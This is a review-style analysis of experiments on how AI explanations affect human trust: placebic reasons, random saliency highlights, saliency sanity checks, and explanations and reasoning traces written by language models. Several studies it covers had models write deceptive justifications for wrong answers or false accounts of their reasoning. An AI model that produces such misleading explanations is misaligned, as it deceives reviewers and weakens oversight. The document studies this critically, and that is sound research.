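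The effect may also depend on the reader. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed each of about 225 people 60 blurred photographs with labels from an AI. One group saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy." A second group saw the label with a placebic reason ("because it looks like a trophy"), and a third saw the label with an informative reason ("because it has a gold-colored cup and a white square base"). Participants rated how much they agreed with each label on a seven-point scale. A fifth of the labels were wrong, and the two groups given reasons saw them for these labels too. For instance, the informative reason for calling the trophy a medal was that it was circular, gold and hanging from a ribbon.

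People who were less comfortable with technology agreed more with the AI when it gave no explanation, as did people who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel unpleasant emotions such as anxiety. Among people with low neuroticism, the type of explanation made no difference. Conscientiousness, or how careful and organised someone is, had no significant effect.

Placebic and informative explanations had very similar effects in this experiment. The effect of an explanation varied with people's comfort with technology (coefficients of 0.27 for informative explanations and 0.21 for placebic ones) and with their neuroticism (−0.13 and −0.15). The differences between the two types are no larger than the standard errors, so there is no sign that the content of the explanation affected either pattern. People seem to have reacted to the extra text, some of them negatively.

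Shymanski and colleagues cite the study by Pias and colleagues as finding that placebic explanations strongly improved agreement compared with no explanation, but Pias and colleagues report no such overall effect. They found differences between people, some of whom agreed less when given a placebic explanation.

Pias and colleagues recommend not giving explanations to users who are high in neuroticism and uncomfortable with technology. This assumes that agreeing with the AI is good, but the AI was wrong a fifth of the time, and they did not report agreement separately for right and wrong labels. Explanations may have made these users more sceptical of the wrong labels, in which case withholding explanations would do harm. The study also measured comfort with technology with a single statement, and five personality traits with only ten items.

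### Invented reasons for Eurovision predictions

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested "bogus" explanations, which, unlike those above, were meant to deceive people about how a system had reached a particular answer. Eighty people listened to clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers. Half also saw an explanation for each prediction.

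The researchers, not an AI, generated the predictions from each person's own guesses so that they would be right exactly half the time and would often contradict the person. To produce the explanations, they picked a random line from the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why. The explanations were fluent and specific. In one, ChatGPT praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although participants had been told that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

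When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer about 8% of the time, with or without explanations. When their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they switched 7% of the time with explanations and 9% without. Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. These results are compatible with explanations lowering the share of people who switched by as much as 25 percentage points or raising it by as much as 10, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether sham explanations mislead people.

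On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without. Yet people who saw explanations were more doubtful that the AI could pick the next Eurovision winner. Spillner and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what people say and what they do. The evidence for it is weak, since only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire and none of the differences was significant. Before anyone saw a prediction, the group that would see explanations had also got more songs right (70%, compared with 63% in the other group) and taken longer over their guesses. They may have had better reasons to stick to their answers.

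In the comments, 23 people said how plausible they found the explanations, and only two called them implausible. One noticed that the explanations contradicted one another. Nobody pointed out that some explanations relied on information the AI did not have. People can evidently miss such clues even when the explanations haven't persuaded them. Spillner and colleagues planned a second study to compare sham explanations with faithful ones.

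Asking people to answer first may have made them attached to their own guesses. People also trust their own taste when it comes to Eurovision. Both would make it hard for any explanation, real or invented, to have an effect.

### How far a bare verdict moves people

People in another experiment also answered before they saw the AI's view, and many did change their minds. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked about 300 people to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated AI fact-checker then gave its verdict, and people rated the statement again. The verdict was wrong for five of the ten statements.

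One group saw only the verdict, for example that the statement was likely to be true "based on the data collected by the system". Another group also saw a poor explanation, which was irrelevant, vague or supported the opposite conclusion. Some explanations of statements about humans were about cats. The third group saw a plausible explanation that ChatGPT had written to support the verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

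The bare verdict moved between 43% and 67% of people towards the AI's view, depending on the statement. Averaging the published figures across statements gives these results:

| | Moved towards a wrong verdict | Moved towards a right verdict | Changed sides, all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55% | 60% | 24% |
| Verdict and poor explanation | 59% | 61% | 25% |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 72% | 66% | 35% |

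"Changed sides" means that someone went from believing a statement to disbelieving it or the reverse, or took a side after having no opinion.

People who saw a poor explanation with the AI's verdict moved towards that verdict about as often as people who saw no explanation. In Sergeeva and colleagues' analysis, adding a poor explanation significantly increased movement towards the AI's view for only one of ten statements. Of those who saw poor explanations, 29% commented that the questions and answers didn't match. The poor explanations weren't purely placebic, because some of them argued against the verdict. An empty but sensible explanation might have persuaded more people.

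The plausible explanations had an additional effect, which was larger when the AI was wrong. People may have had less room to move when the AI was right, since someone already certain that a true statement is true can't move any further towards a correct verdict. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people find false arguments more convincing. Even so, the plausible explanations did harm. On three of the five statements with wrong verdicts, the majority had the right answer at first. It kept the right answer on all three after a bare verdict, lost it on one after poor explanations, and ended up wrong on all three after plausible ones.

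Some of the change in ratings may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people sometimes give a slightly different answer when asked again, and nobody rated the statements twice without seeing a verdict. The average shift after a bare verdict was between about 1.6 and 3.7 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The scale also helps explain why the results look so different from those of the Eurovision experiment, where people could only keep their answer or reverse it. Still, about a quarter of the health ratings crossed to the other side of the scale after a bare verdict. Participants also had little incentive to be accurate, and many probably had no strong opinions about the statements.

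People's stated trust in the fact-checker was at best moderately related to how much they changed their judgments, and the relationship was generally weaker when the explanations were plausible. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people judge a plausible explanation on its merits, but rely on their general opinion of the system when they have nothing better to judge by.

When a study compares a placebic explanation with none, people in the group without explanations still see the AI's answer, which may already have persuaded many of them. A presence effect close to zero can therefore mean that people ignored the empty reason, but it doesn't mean that they judged the case for themselves.

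### The studies side by side

Unless otherwise noted, the table compares each empty, poor or invented explanation with no explanation. A dash means the study's main results were ratings.

| Study | People | Explanation tested | Trust or satisfaction | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | 30 | "Necessary for the algorithm", plus a promise of the best result | Much higher than with none, somewhat lower than with real explanations; no significance tests | 4 of 10 chose the salad, as with real explanations; 0 of 10 with none |
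| Shymanski and colleagues, pensions | 189 | Restated that the recommended ages were best, or listed known factors | No significant gain in satisfaction with practice; satisfaction with the agent equivalent to real explanations | Test errors equivalent to none, and larger than with real explanations |
| Shymanski and colleagues, chess | 108, with 70 in the test analysis | "This move is the most advantageous" | No significant differences in satisfaction | Better than none in practice; worse than real explanations in the test |
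| Ooge and colleagues | 37 | "This is what Wiski's algorithm calculated" | No significant gain; combined trust score lower than with real explanations | More recommendations accepted (one-sided p = .039) |
| Liu | 491 | Placebic reasons for decisions by an AI with human-made or machine-learned rules | Higher trust only where people connected the reason with humans | — |
| Pias and colleagues | About 225 | "Because it looks like a trophy" | Not measured | Less agreement among people with high neuroticism or low comfort with technology |
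| Spillner and colleagues | 80 | ChatGPT's reasons based on random lyrics | Slightly higher trust, not significant (31 people) | About 8% switched to the AI's answer either way |
| Sergeeva and colleagues | About 300 | Irrelevant, vague or contradictory reasons | Stated trust at best moderately related to changes of opinion | 60% moved towards the AI's verdict, compared with 58% for the verdict alone |

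## Random and irrelevant highlights

Many AI explanations are highlights rather than sentences. A moderator sees four words of a post in colour, or a doctor sees part of a scan marked in red. These highlights, called feature attributions, are supposed to show which parts of the input drove the output. A researcher can easily fake them by colouring random words in the same way.

### How highlights are made and faked

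The simplest case is a linear model, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model for detecting fake hotel reviews gives "my" a weight of 0.8, "Chicago" 0.5, "bathroom" −0.6 and "the" 0.01, and calls a review fake if the total is above zero. To explain the result, software ranks the words by the size of their weights, ignoring the signs, and colours the top few. The reader sees "my" in the darkest shade, then "bathroom", then "Chicago". This highlight is faithful because the weights do produce the output, but it doesn't show whether each word counted towards the review being fake or genuine.

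A neural network has no single weight for each word or pixel, so researchers often use the gradient instead. If S(x) is the network's score for "dog" given an image x, the gradient ∂S/∂x measures, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A saliency map shows the sizes of these numbers as a picture that is brightest where a small change would affect the score most. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the weights (w₁, w₂).

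Researchers make sham highlights by choosing words at random, while keeping the colour and the number of words the same as in real highlights. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, did this with tweets of about 15 words, highlighting four in each. To check how much information the random highlights carried, they deleted everything except the four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. Their most accurate classifier gave the same answer as before 98% of the time with faithful highlights and 74% of the time with random ones. Guessing would have given about 50%.

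So the random highlights still contained some information. If four of a tweet's 15 words matter most, a random draw of four will include at least one of them about three-quarters of the time. Therefore, comparing faithful highlights with random ones probably understates the content effect, at least for short texts.

### Fake hotel reviews

Random highlights can make people follow an AI more often. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by other workers. On their own, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while a linear model was right 87% of the time. Each group had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every right answer.

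One group saw only the model's verdict, another saw the verdict with the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted, and a third saw it with ten random words highlighted. People followed the verdict 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones. Both rates were significantly higher than the rate with the verdict alone.

The accuracy figures show roughly how large the presence effect was. A person is right when accepting a right verdict or rejecting a wrong one, so

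accuracy = 0.87 × P(accept | AI right) + 0.13 × [1 − P(accept | AI wrong)].

People who saw only the verdict were right 61.9% of the time and accepted right verdicts more often than wrong ones, so they can't have followed more than about 66% of the verdicts. The presence effect was therefore at least 7 points, compared with a content effect of about 5.

With real highlights, people's accuracy rose to 72.5%. By the same formula, they accepted about 79% of the model's right verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones. People without highlights accepted at most about 66% of either, so real highlights increased overreliance by at least 8 points. People did better overall because they followed the model more often and it was usually right.

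Lai and Tan report p < .001 for the difference between real and random highlights. Treating the 1,600 judgments in each group as independent gives about the same result. Since they came from only 80 people, the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than it looks.

Another result suggests that almost any extra detail can have this effect. Lai and Tan told some people that the model was right only about 50% of the time, which would make it useless for this task. These people still did significantly better than those told nothing about its accuracy, because they followed it more. When the statement also explained that this meant "5 out of 10 times", people followed the model about 10% less, which was no longer significantly different from the group told nothing.

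Participants were unlikely to notice that the highlights were random, because they didn't know which words indicate a fake review. Even when Lai and Tan showed other groups real highlights without a verdict, accuracy barely improved. One participant had tried to apply a pattern from a training example, a fake review that used "my" many times.

### Offensive tweets

Most people have a better idea of which words make a tweet offensive. Papenmeier and colleagues recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid answers, to act as moderators for a company with a young audience. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then saw the same tweets with a classifier's labels, were told these were "very similar" tweets, and labelled them again.

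The researchers used three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. They made the worst one by training it on reversed labels. Each participant saw one classifier, with faithful highlights, random highlights or none, so there were nine groups of about 32 people. Afterwards, they answered a 19-item trust questionnaire. The average scores were:

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Random highlights | Faithful highlights |
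|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Highlights never raised reported trust. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered it significantly, and people also felt they understood the system less (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.7 without highlights and 3.8 with faithful ones). With the 97% classifier, people trusted the system equally whether its highlights were faithful or random. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people were more alert with the 76% classifier because they had seen it make three or four mistakes.

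To measure behaviour, the researchers counted how often people changed their labels. This table covers tweets that a person had first labelled correctly and the classifier got wrong. It gives the share of these on which people switched to the wrong label:

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Random highlights | Faithful highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 6% | 17% | 36% |
| 76% | 11% | 13% | 12% |
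| 3% | 9% | 7% | 7% |

With the 97% classifier, faithful highlights misled people about twice as often as random ones did, although people reported the same trust with both. When the classifier was right, people switched to its label 32% of the time with faithful highlights, 19% with random ones and 26% with none. The faithful highlights seem to have persuaded people whether the classifier was right or wrong.

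But the 97% classifier gave each person only one opportunity to be misled, so these percentages represent about 2, 5 and 11 people. The difference between faithful highlights and no highlights was significant. The difference between faithful and random highlights has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +40 points, so it could be due to chance. With the 76% classifier, which gave people more opportunities to be misled, highlights made almost no difference.

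Random highlights may have helped some people using the 76% classifier. When the classifier repeated a person's mistake, people with random highlights corrected it 19% of the time, compared with 9% for faithful highlights and 5% for none. Perhaps the strange highlights made them reread the tweet. Papenmeier and colleagues count these corrections as a sign of mistrust, though here mistrust led to the right answer. They describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable.

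Three of these researchers also co-wrote a follow-up on trust, accuracy and explanations, *It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022). *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of such experiments, classes the follow-up's results on reported trust as mixed. Other researchers cite the follow-up as evidence that people's reported trust is a poor guide to whether they will rely on a system.

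### Cats, dogs and wallpaper

In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues' *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), irrelevant highlights had the opposite of a placebo effect. Sixty students looked at 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw boxes either over the animal's most telling features, such as its eyes, ears and snout, or over the background and nondescript patches of fur.

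The researchers drew the boxes by hand and made the irrelevant ones irrelevant on purpose. They tested the boxes on a separate group of 14 people and revised or dropped any that didn't come across as intended.

The students then saw 50 new photographs and predicted whether the classifier would label each one correctly. Those who had seen irrelevant boxes expected more mistakes than those who had seen sensible boxes (p < .01) or none (p < .001), and they underestimated the accuracy they had observed. When the researchers asked for the classifier's accuracy as a percentage, students who had seen irrelevant boxes gave lower estimates than those who had seen none (p < .05). Sensible boxes didn't raise estimated accuracy on either measure compared with no boxes.

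This lower opinion of the classifier was arguably reasonable. A classifier that recognises cats by the wallpaper behind them may do well on 40 photographs and fail on the next 50. Nourani and colleagues point out that a real classifier might well use grass or a patch of fur, in which case the strange-looking highlight would be faithful. A developer who replaced that highlight with a box around the face would make the system look better while hiding a weakness.

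The procedure also made the nonsensical highlights hard to miss, because students who saw boxes had to rate how well the highlighted area explained the label after every photograph. People don't usually look so carefully. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study of AI decision support, found that participants often spent little time on the explanation. Nourani and colleagues also didn't measure reliance, since anyone can tell a cat from a dog without help.

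### Nonsense that people can see

People may penalize a system for irrelevant highlights only when they can tell that the highlights are irrelevant, which would explain most of these results. Anyone can see that a box over wallpaper has nothing to do with a cat, and many people would notice if the highlighting in an offensive tweet skipped the insult. Few people know which words mark a fake hotel review, so random highlights there look as good as real ones.

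If this is right, people respond to how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is. They would trust a highlight less if it looked odd, even if it were faithful, and would accept a fake one that looked sensible.

The experiments differ in other ways, though. Irrelevant highlights lowered people's opinions of the cat-and-dog classifier and the 76% tweet classifier, while random highlights changed people's behaviour with the hotel reviews. Random highlights might lower opinions and increase compliance at the same time, whether or not people realise they are random. The results for the 97% tweet classifier weakly suggest this. With random highlights, people reported less trust than with no highlights (2.7 against 3.0) but switched to the wrong label more often (17% against 6%), though the difference in switching is only about three people.

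The difficulty of the task is another possible explanation. People who can only guess whether a review is fake have good reason to follow a model, and may need little encouragement. The explanations in the previous section don't fit the hypothesis neatly either, since the nutrition app's sentences were easy to recognize as empty and people still reported much more trust.

A better test would use the same task and change only how easily people can spot irrelevant highlights. Researchers could teach half the participants the signs of a fake hotel review. According to Lai and Tan, for example, fake reviews tend to be less specific about the layout of a place and to use less concrete language. Everyone would then see a verdict with faithful highlights, random highlights or none. If the hypothesis is right, random highlights should make untrained people accept more verdicts, both correct and incorrect,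 but have no such effect on trained people. Asking everyone about trust would also show whether stated trust and acceptance of verdicts move in opposite directions.

### Sham highlights that nobody intended

A highlight can be a sham even when its developers believe it is real. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular saliency maps depended on what an image classifier had learned. They made a map for a trained network, then replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made the map again. They repeated this layer by layer until nothing the network had learned was left.

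At each step they compared the new map with the original. One measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels by importance in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A map that explains a trained network should change a great deal when what the network learned is erased.

The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. The maps from a method that combined it with GradCAM also stayed the same.

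Other methods gave mixed results. One scores each pixel by multiplying its brightness by its gradient. When the researchers kept the scores' plus and minus signs, randomising the top layers soon brought the rank correlation to zero. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several rounds of randomisation.

In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, a black pixel has a value of 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient is. Only the digit can be highlighted, even if the network's weights are random. The digit's shape in the map comes from the image itself, even though the map looks as if the network has found the digit.

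Outlines can also appear without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a very small one-layer network, where the gradient at each pixel depends on which surrounding units are active. In an even patch of sky, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up in the map. They also found that an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that involves no classifier, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

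In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorise them but can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a network that had learned to read digits. The researchers give the example of a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses. If its explanations were the same as those for a network trained on the true diagnoses, they could not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

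Viewers hope to see a map that traces the outline of a bird, so such a map is unlikely to provoke the reaction that boxes over wallpaper did. A developer who chooses the method with the most convincing pictures could therefore choose a sham method by accident.

### What the randomisation test can't show

These findings concern image classifiers from 2018, and later researchers disputed how to interpret them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images and the task. If a photograph contains only a bird, a map of what the network uses will look similar to a map of the bird's outline. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked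 different from those of a random network. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

How researchers randomise the weights also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). It found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation. It also suggests that random weights may make gradients noisier. If so, a map could change partly because of the noise, which would make the test easier to pass.

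The test remains in use despite these objections. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to systems that locate objects in images. A review of gradient methods, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), repeats the original verdict that guided backpropagation can't help users understand a model. Papers that introduce new methods, such as *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), also report that their methods pass the test.

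The 2025 paper found that its maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That goes too far, because passing the test shows only that the maps changed when the weights did. Even the random highlights on the tweets would pass if the software picked new words each time, since few of the words highlighted before randomisation would be highlighted again after it. Failing the test is still a good reason to doubt a method, at least for that task.

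In 2026 the test is therefore still useful mainly for ruling methods out. Stronger evidence has to come from the model's output. For example, Papenmeier and colleagues deleted all but four words of each tweet to see whether the classifier would give the same answer. This check is also imperfect, because the classifier may treat four isolated words differently from a normal tweet. But it did distinguish the faithful highlights from the random ones, while participants using the 97% classifier trusted both equally.

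## Explanations and reasoning written by language models

A language model can write a fluent, specific reason for almost any output. If asked why a bank refused a loan, it might cite the applicant's debts and her recent change of job. If told that the bank approved the same loan, it might write just as fluently that her income easily covers the repayments. Such explanations may be equally convincing whether the output is right or wrong. They aren't placebic, though, because they are rarely empty.

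For a reviewer, the result would be much the same as with a placebo. A placebo explanation is the same for every output, so it can make people accept more outputs but doesn't help them find the wrong ones. A specific explanation could help, because the explanation of a wrong answer may contain a step that doesn't follow or a claim the reader knows is false. Whether it does depends on how often readers notice these errors.

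### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod and colleagues tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged the AI's answers to eight problems, four of which were the same for everyone. Four of the answers were wrong. People earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

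The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that generates a reasoning trace (intermediate text that comes before the answer) and lets users see it. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by a second model in under 250 words
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, for which a third model had to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong
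- the answer with arguments for and against it, also by the third model, with up to 250 words for each side

The summary condition most resembles everyday use, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries rather than full traces.

The main outcome was the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust. The last column of the table gives sensitivity, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

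| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

The people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Every kind of explanation lowered false trust.

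This doesn't fit the paper's abstract, which calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. One-sided explanations did increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of wrong ones. An empty explanation would be unlikely to produce that pattern, because it would be the same for right and wrong answers. If the difference is real, the content of the traces helped people.

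All four kinds of explanation in the table lowered false trust below the answer-only level, and both the summaries and the arguments for and against made people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also write that only the arguments for and against had either effect, which the table contradicts.

The arguments for and against improved people's sensitivity about as much as the traces did, but barely changed their criterion (−0.19, compared with −0.18 for the answer alone). With traces, the criterion fell to −0.39, so people needed less evidence to accept an answer. If these figures are reliable, a reviewer who mainly wants to stop wrong answers would do better with the arguments for and against.

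### How much the exam study can show

These results may not be reliable, since each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments. (The percentages for two of the groups fit 96 judgments, so the analysis seems to leave out one person in each.) If the judgments are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in acceptance with traces is roughly +2 to +28 points for right answers and −14 to +14 for wrong ones. The experiment therefore can't rule out that traces increase overreliance considerably, or that they reduce it.

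The paper's significance tests compare each condition only with the arguments for and against, not with the answer alone, so whether traces raise acceptance compared with no explanation is untested.

Of the 12 tests on people's judgments, two were significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with arguments for and against (p = .017), and people shown only the answer made fewer correct judgments than people shown both sides (p = .032). Neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for running 12 tests, which requires a p-value below about .004. The paper also gives simpler confidence intervals for the same two comparisons, and both include zero.

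Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did find what Palod and colleagues describe in their abstract. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, they had people think aloud while reading a language model's responses, and then measured reliance. Explanations made people rely on the model more, including when its answers were wrong, but inconsistencies in an explanation reduced this overreliance. If an explanation gives two different dates for the same event, for instance, readers can tell that something is wrong without knowing the right date.

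This suggests one way a trace could help. R1's traces include second thoughts and checks, so a reader might notice the model going back and forth on a problem it then gets wrong. A one-sided explanation leaves these out. The exam study can't confirm this, because the trace and the one-sided explanation differ in many other ways, including length.

### What people found helpful

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the arguments for and against, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces.

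The text participants favoured could not have contained the information they were asked about, because a different model had written it after seeing only the problem and R1's answer. The traces did come from R1, although a trace does not necessarily reflect a model's actual reasoning.

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted only 36%, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time. People were asked about helpfulness after they judged the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a satisfying trace makes people careless.

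The effect of an explanation also seemed to depend on what people knew. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they could solve the problem. These are the shares of correct judgments:

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| One-sided explanation | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Reasoning trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
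| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best without any explanation, and worst with the arguments for and against. Perhaps some of them abandoned a correct judgment after reading the arguments. The subgroups are small, though, and different people may have claimed to know the answer in each condition.

It isn't clear that the arguments against an answer worked because of their content. In the example that Palod and colleagues publish, R1 has solved a calculus problem correctly. The arguments against its answer mostly list possible mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting a factor of a half, without identifying one in the solution. Doubts like these would fit almost any calculus problem, which makes them close to placebic. A general warning that the answer could be wrong might have had the same effect, and an experiment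 could test this by giving one group such a warning.

### Arguments for false headlines

The one-sided explanations were misleading whenever R1's answer was wrong. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested misleading explanations with many more people in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. These explanations aren't placebos, but the experiment shows how much an argument adds to a verdict given alone.

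In the main experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and they could revise their rating. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw a reason introduced by "because". Everyone received both right and wrong labels.

GPT-3, an older language model, wrote the reasons. To get a misleading reason for a true headline, the researchers gave it the headline and the words "This is FALSE because" and let it finish the sentence. They generated five reasons of each kind per headline and selected from the best, ending up with 28 headlines. People therefore saw good examples of GPT-3's writing, though current models write much better.

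The paper's regression model implies these average ratings after people had seen the AI's feedback:

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

When people saw only a wrong label, they still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but when they also saw a misleading explanation, they believed the false headlines more. Most of the harm still came from the label. A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with a right one, and explanations widened this gap by 0.32 points (p = .009). For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.01 points, and explanations widened that gap by 0.40 points.

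The label's effect on true headlines was −1.01 (0.71 − 1.72), and the explanation's was −0.40 (0.32 − 0.72). Each is the sum of the effect on false headlines and an interaction term, which measures how much the effect differs between true and false headlines. Danry and colleagues report larger effects for true headlines, −1.72 and −0.72, but these are the interaction terms alone.

The researchers also gave 610 people trivia statements, though the abstract doesn't mention this. A wrong label alone made people believe false statements (average 3.48) more than true ones (2.43). Adding a misleading explanation had no significant effect, with averages of 3.47 and 2.25. The explanation may have added little because people had so little idea of the answers that they simply followed the label.

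According to the paper's title, deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. People's ratings of headlines moved by an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. But as with Sergeeva and colleagues' health claims, the difference may be because ratings had less room to move when the AI was right.

### When the reason doesn't support the conclusion

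Danry and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be right. Suppose a false headline claims that a town has banned bicycles. The explanation "It is true because the town's laws prohibit all bicycles" is valid, although its premise is false. "It is true because the town has had many bicycle accidents" is invalid, since a town can have accidents without a ban.

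People believed false headlines less when the misleading explanation was invalid (p = .02), so they were not responding only to the presence of a reason. Their average rating after an invalid explanation was about 2.35, almost the same as after a wrong label alone. For true headlines, invalid explanations reduced belief as much as valid ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that making people believe something false takes a sounder argument than making them doubt something true.

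The result for false headlines is some evidence against a pure presence effect, but it isn't strong. The researchers didn't assign validity at random. Each headline had one misleading explanation, which was either valid or invalid, so the comparison is between different headlines, of which there were only 28. The paper is also unclear about which ratings the analysis covers. The text says the analysis was limited to ratings with explanations, but the table lists all 11,780 ratings.

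Danry and colleagues gave people a short test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist an intuitive but wrong first answer. Scores made no significant difference to how much people followed wrong labels on headlines, whether or not the labels came with explanations.

People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading a misleading explanation (p = .02). They rated their knowledge after giving their opinion of the headline, so the explanation may have made some of them feel knowledgeable.

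People who trusted the AI more followed its wrong labels further, but trust did not significantly change how much an explanation added to the effect. This fits Sergeeva and colleagues' suggestion that people judge a plausible explanation on its merits. Here too the order of the questions matters, because people answered the trust questionnaire at the end, after the AI had persuaded some of them.

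### Ratings of one explanation at a time

A reviewer normally sees only one explanation for each output. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Would You Suggest That?* that people can fail to distinguish between explanations they see separately, even though they have clear preferences when they see them together.

Researchers asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter using AI assistants to find a headline for an article. Participants saw 11 kinds of response, mostly written by language models. Some gave only a headline, and others explained it before or after giving it. For some responses, the researchers told the model to give a false account of its reasoning. One kind of response said only that the model had thought carefully about its answer. This is a placebic explanation, although the researchers classed these responses as having no explanation.

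People first rated each response by itself. Their agreement with "I trust this assistant" averaged close to 4 out of 5. The kind of response made no significant difference to their trust (p = .60), to whether they thought the response made sense (p = .86), or to whether they thought it was useful (p = .92).

Participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, and the differences were large. They ranked ordinary explanations above deliberately false ones, and both above the claim to have thought carefully. Some commented that this claim made them trust the response less. In the terms of the three-arm design, there was a clear content effect when people could compare responses and no detectable one when they couldn't.

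The researchers didn't run an equivalence test on the separate ratings, so people may not have trusted all the responses equally. Ranking makes small preferences look large, because the ranking will be unanimous even if everyone thinks one response is only very slightly better than another. Each prompt also produced its own headline, so people may have been ranking the headlines as well as the explanations.

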